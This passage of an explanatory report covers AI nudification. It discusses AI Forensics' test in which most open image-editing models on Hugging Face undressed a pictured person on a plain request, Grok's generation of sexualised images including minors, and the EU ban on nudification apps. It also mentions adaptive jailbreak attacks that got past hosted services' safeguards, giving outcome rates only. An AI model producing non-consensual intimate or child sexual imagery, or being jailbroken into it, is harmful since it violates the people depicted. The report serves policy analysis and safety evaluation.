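The attacks on hosted services above all relied on disguise or search. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, tested whether attacks on popular open models needed either. On 25 June 2026, it selected the models behind the most prominent image-editing apps on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and run small apps called Spaces. *Unmoderated by Design* (AI Forensics, 2026) reports that seven of the nine leading models complied with one plain request to undress the person in a picture. AI Forensics used an AI-generated person to avoid harming anyone.

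The tester sent one request to each of nine models, so the result of seven out of nine is a share of models and can't be compared with White Circle's 13.33%, which is a share of prompts. The test measures whether a model has any safeguard at all. The sample is small, and the true share among similar models could be anywhere from about 40% to 97%. One request per model also can't distinguish a model that always refuses from one that happened to fail that time. Still, seven models produced the picture from a single undisguised request, which is strong evidence that those models, as the tester ran them, had no working barrier to this kind of picture.

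AI Forensics found signs of output moderation in only 3% of the Spaces it audited. An app's developer can add an image filter even if the underlying model has none, so most of these developers had apparently left out an available safeguard. IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children* contrasts the open models with ChatGPT and Gemini, which have safeguards designed to block such requests. That contrast concerns ordinary requests, and White Circle's results show that hosted services' safeguards can still fail against an adaptive attack.

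The non-profit also set up its own Spaces, which recorded requests without generating anything. Over seven days, these Spaces received more than 1,000 prompts and uploaded pictures. Of the requests, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those (about 61% of the total) were to undress or otherwise sexualise someone. Nearly 7% targeted a minor.

The earlier false-alarm example assumed that one request in a thousand was prohibited, but on these Spaces more than half were. At that rate, an image filter that caught 80% of prohibited pictures and wrongly blocked 5% of harmless ones would block about 490 prohibited pictures and 20 harmless ones per 1,000 requests, so the usual objection that filters mainly inconvenience honest users would hardly apply. The users of a few experimental editing apps do not represent image generator users in general, but they may resemble the users of similar apps.

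In August, AI Forensics said it had built a prototype that automatically identifies Spaces able to produce such pictures. Hugging Face could use a system like this to enforce its existing ban on intimate images made without consent. The system would not affect copies of the models that people run on their own computers.

### Grok

Hosting a model does not by itself make it safe. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) reported on 2 January that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had generated sexualised images of minors in late December, and that xAI had said nothing about them for days. Other outlets had quoted an apology from Grok, but a user had prompted the chatbot to write it, so it was not evidence of what xAI knew or intended to do.

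The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated that Grok had made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that showed children. According to *openai and google take steps to avoid abusive ai imagery*, the social network X halted Grok's image editing on 14 January, although paying users could still use the tool.

The estimate of 3 million sexualised images shows the scale of the failure, an average of about 190 a minute, but not how often Grok refused. That total would mean a 30% success rate if users had made 10 million requests for such images, and 75% if they had made 4 million. The total is still needed alongside a rate, because a service with a low success rate and billions of requests may produce more prohibited pictures than a small app that never refuses.

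### What the European Union requires

The Grok scandal helped produce a new EU law. The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* reports that lawmakers had been pushing for a ban on nudification apps since the controversy began, and that the European Parliament made the ban a condition of the deal on changes to the AI Act. The final vote was 423 in favour and 57 against, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release.

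The EU's ban on AI nudification apps has applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). According to Faisal's *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (2026), it covers realistic images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material as EU law defines it.

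The law goes beyond apps built for this purpose. The provisional agreement from May, as described in the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), prohibits three things:

- placing an AI system on the EU market in order to create such content
- placing one on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent it
- using a system in order to create it

The provision on safety measures matters most for general-purpose generators, whose providers don't intend to create prohibited content but can still break the law if their safeguards are too weak. The Next Web describes this provision as an exception for developers with effective safety measures. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, writes that providers need adequate technical safeguards, such as safe prompt design and abuse detection.

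"Reasonable", "effective" and "adequate" could mean quite different things, and they set no numerical limit. A numerical limit would have to specify the whole measurement, including the attack and the judge. If a regulator capped the attack success rate at 5% of prompts, White Circle's figures for nudity would have GPT-Image-2 passing with human judges, at 3.27%, and narrowly failing with the automated judge, at 5.06%. A provider could also pass by choosing a weak attack.

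White Circle's rates don't show whether any of these services complies with the ban, because the rates cover adult nudity in general and the law covers identifiable people and children. A service may have extra checks for uploaded photographs of real people, or its checks may work less well on image edits than on text descriptions. A regulator would need tests that use the prohibited category or a lawful proxy, such as the AI-generated person that AI Forensics used.

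Another open question is whether a provider with sensible safeguards is liable when an attacker defeats them. Before Parliament adopted the law, AlgorithmWatch proposed in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) that providers should not be liable for misuse by others or for jailbreaks (attacks that get around a model's rules) if they take appropriate measures and their systems do not explicitly facilitate such images. It was particularly concerned about open-source developers. If jailbreaks never led to liability, however, providers would have little legal reason to test beyond plain requests. Yet no current service could comply with a rule that made providers liable for every jailbreak, because White Circle's attack succeeded at least occasionally on every service it tested.

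Open-weight models are the hardest to assess because a provider might include a filter that works perfectly as supplied but that any user can switch off. Whether such a filter counts as a reasonable measure depends on how much misuse the provider must anticipate after release.

National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or, for a company, up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027.
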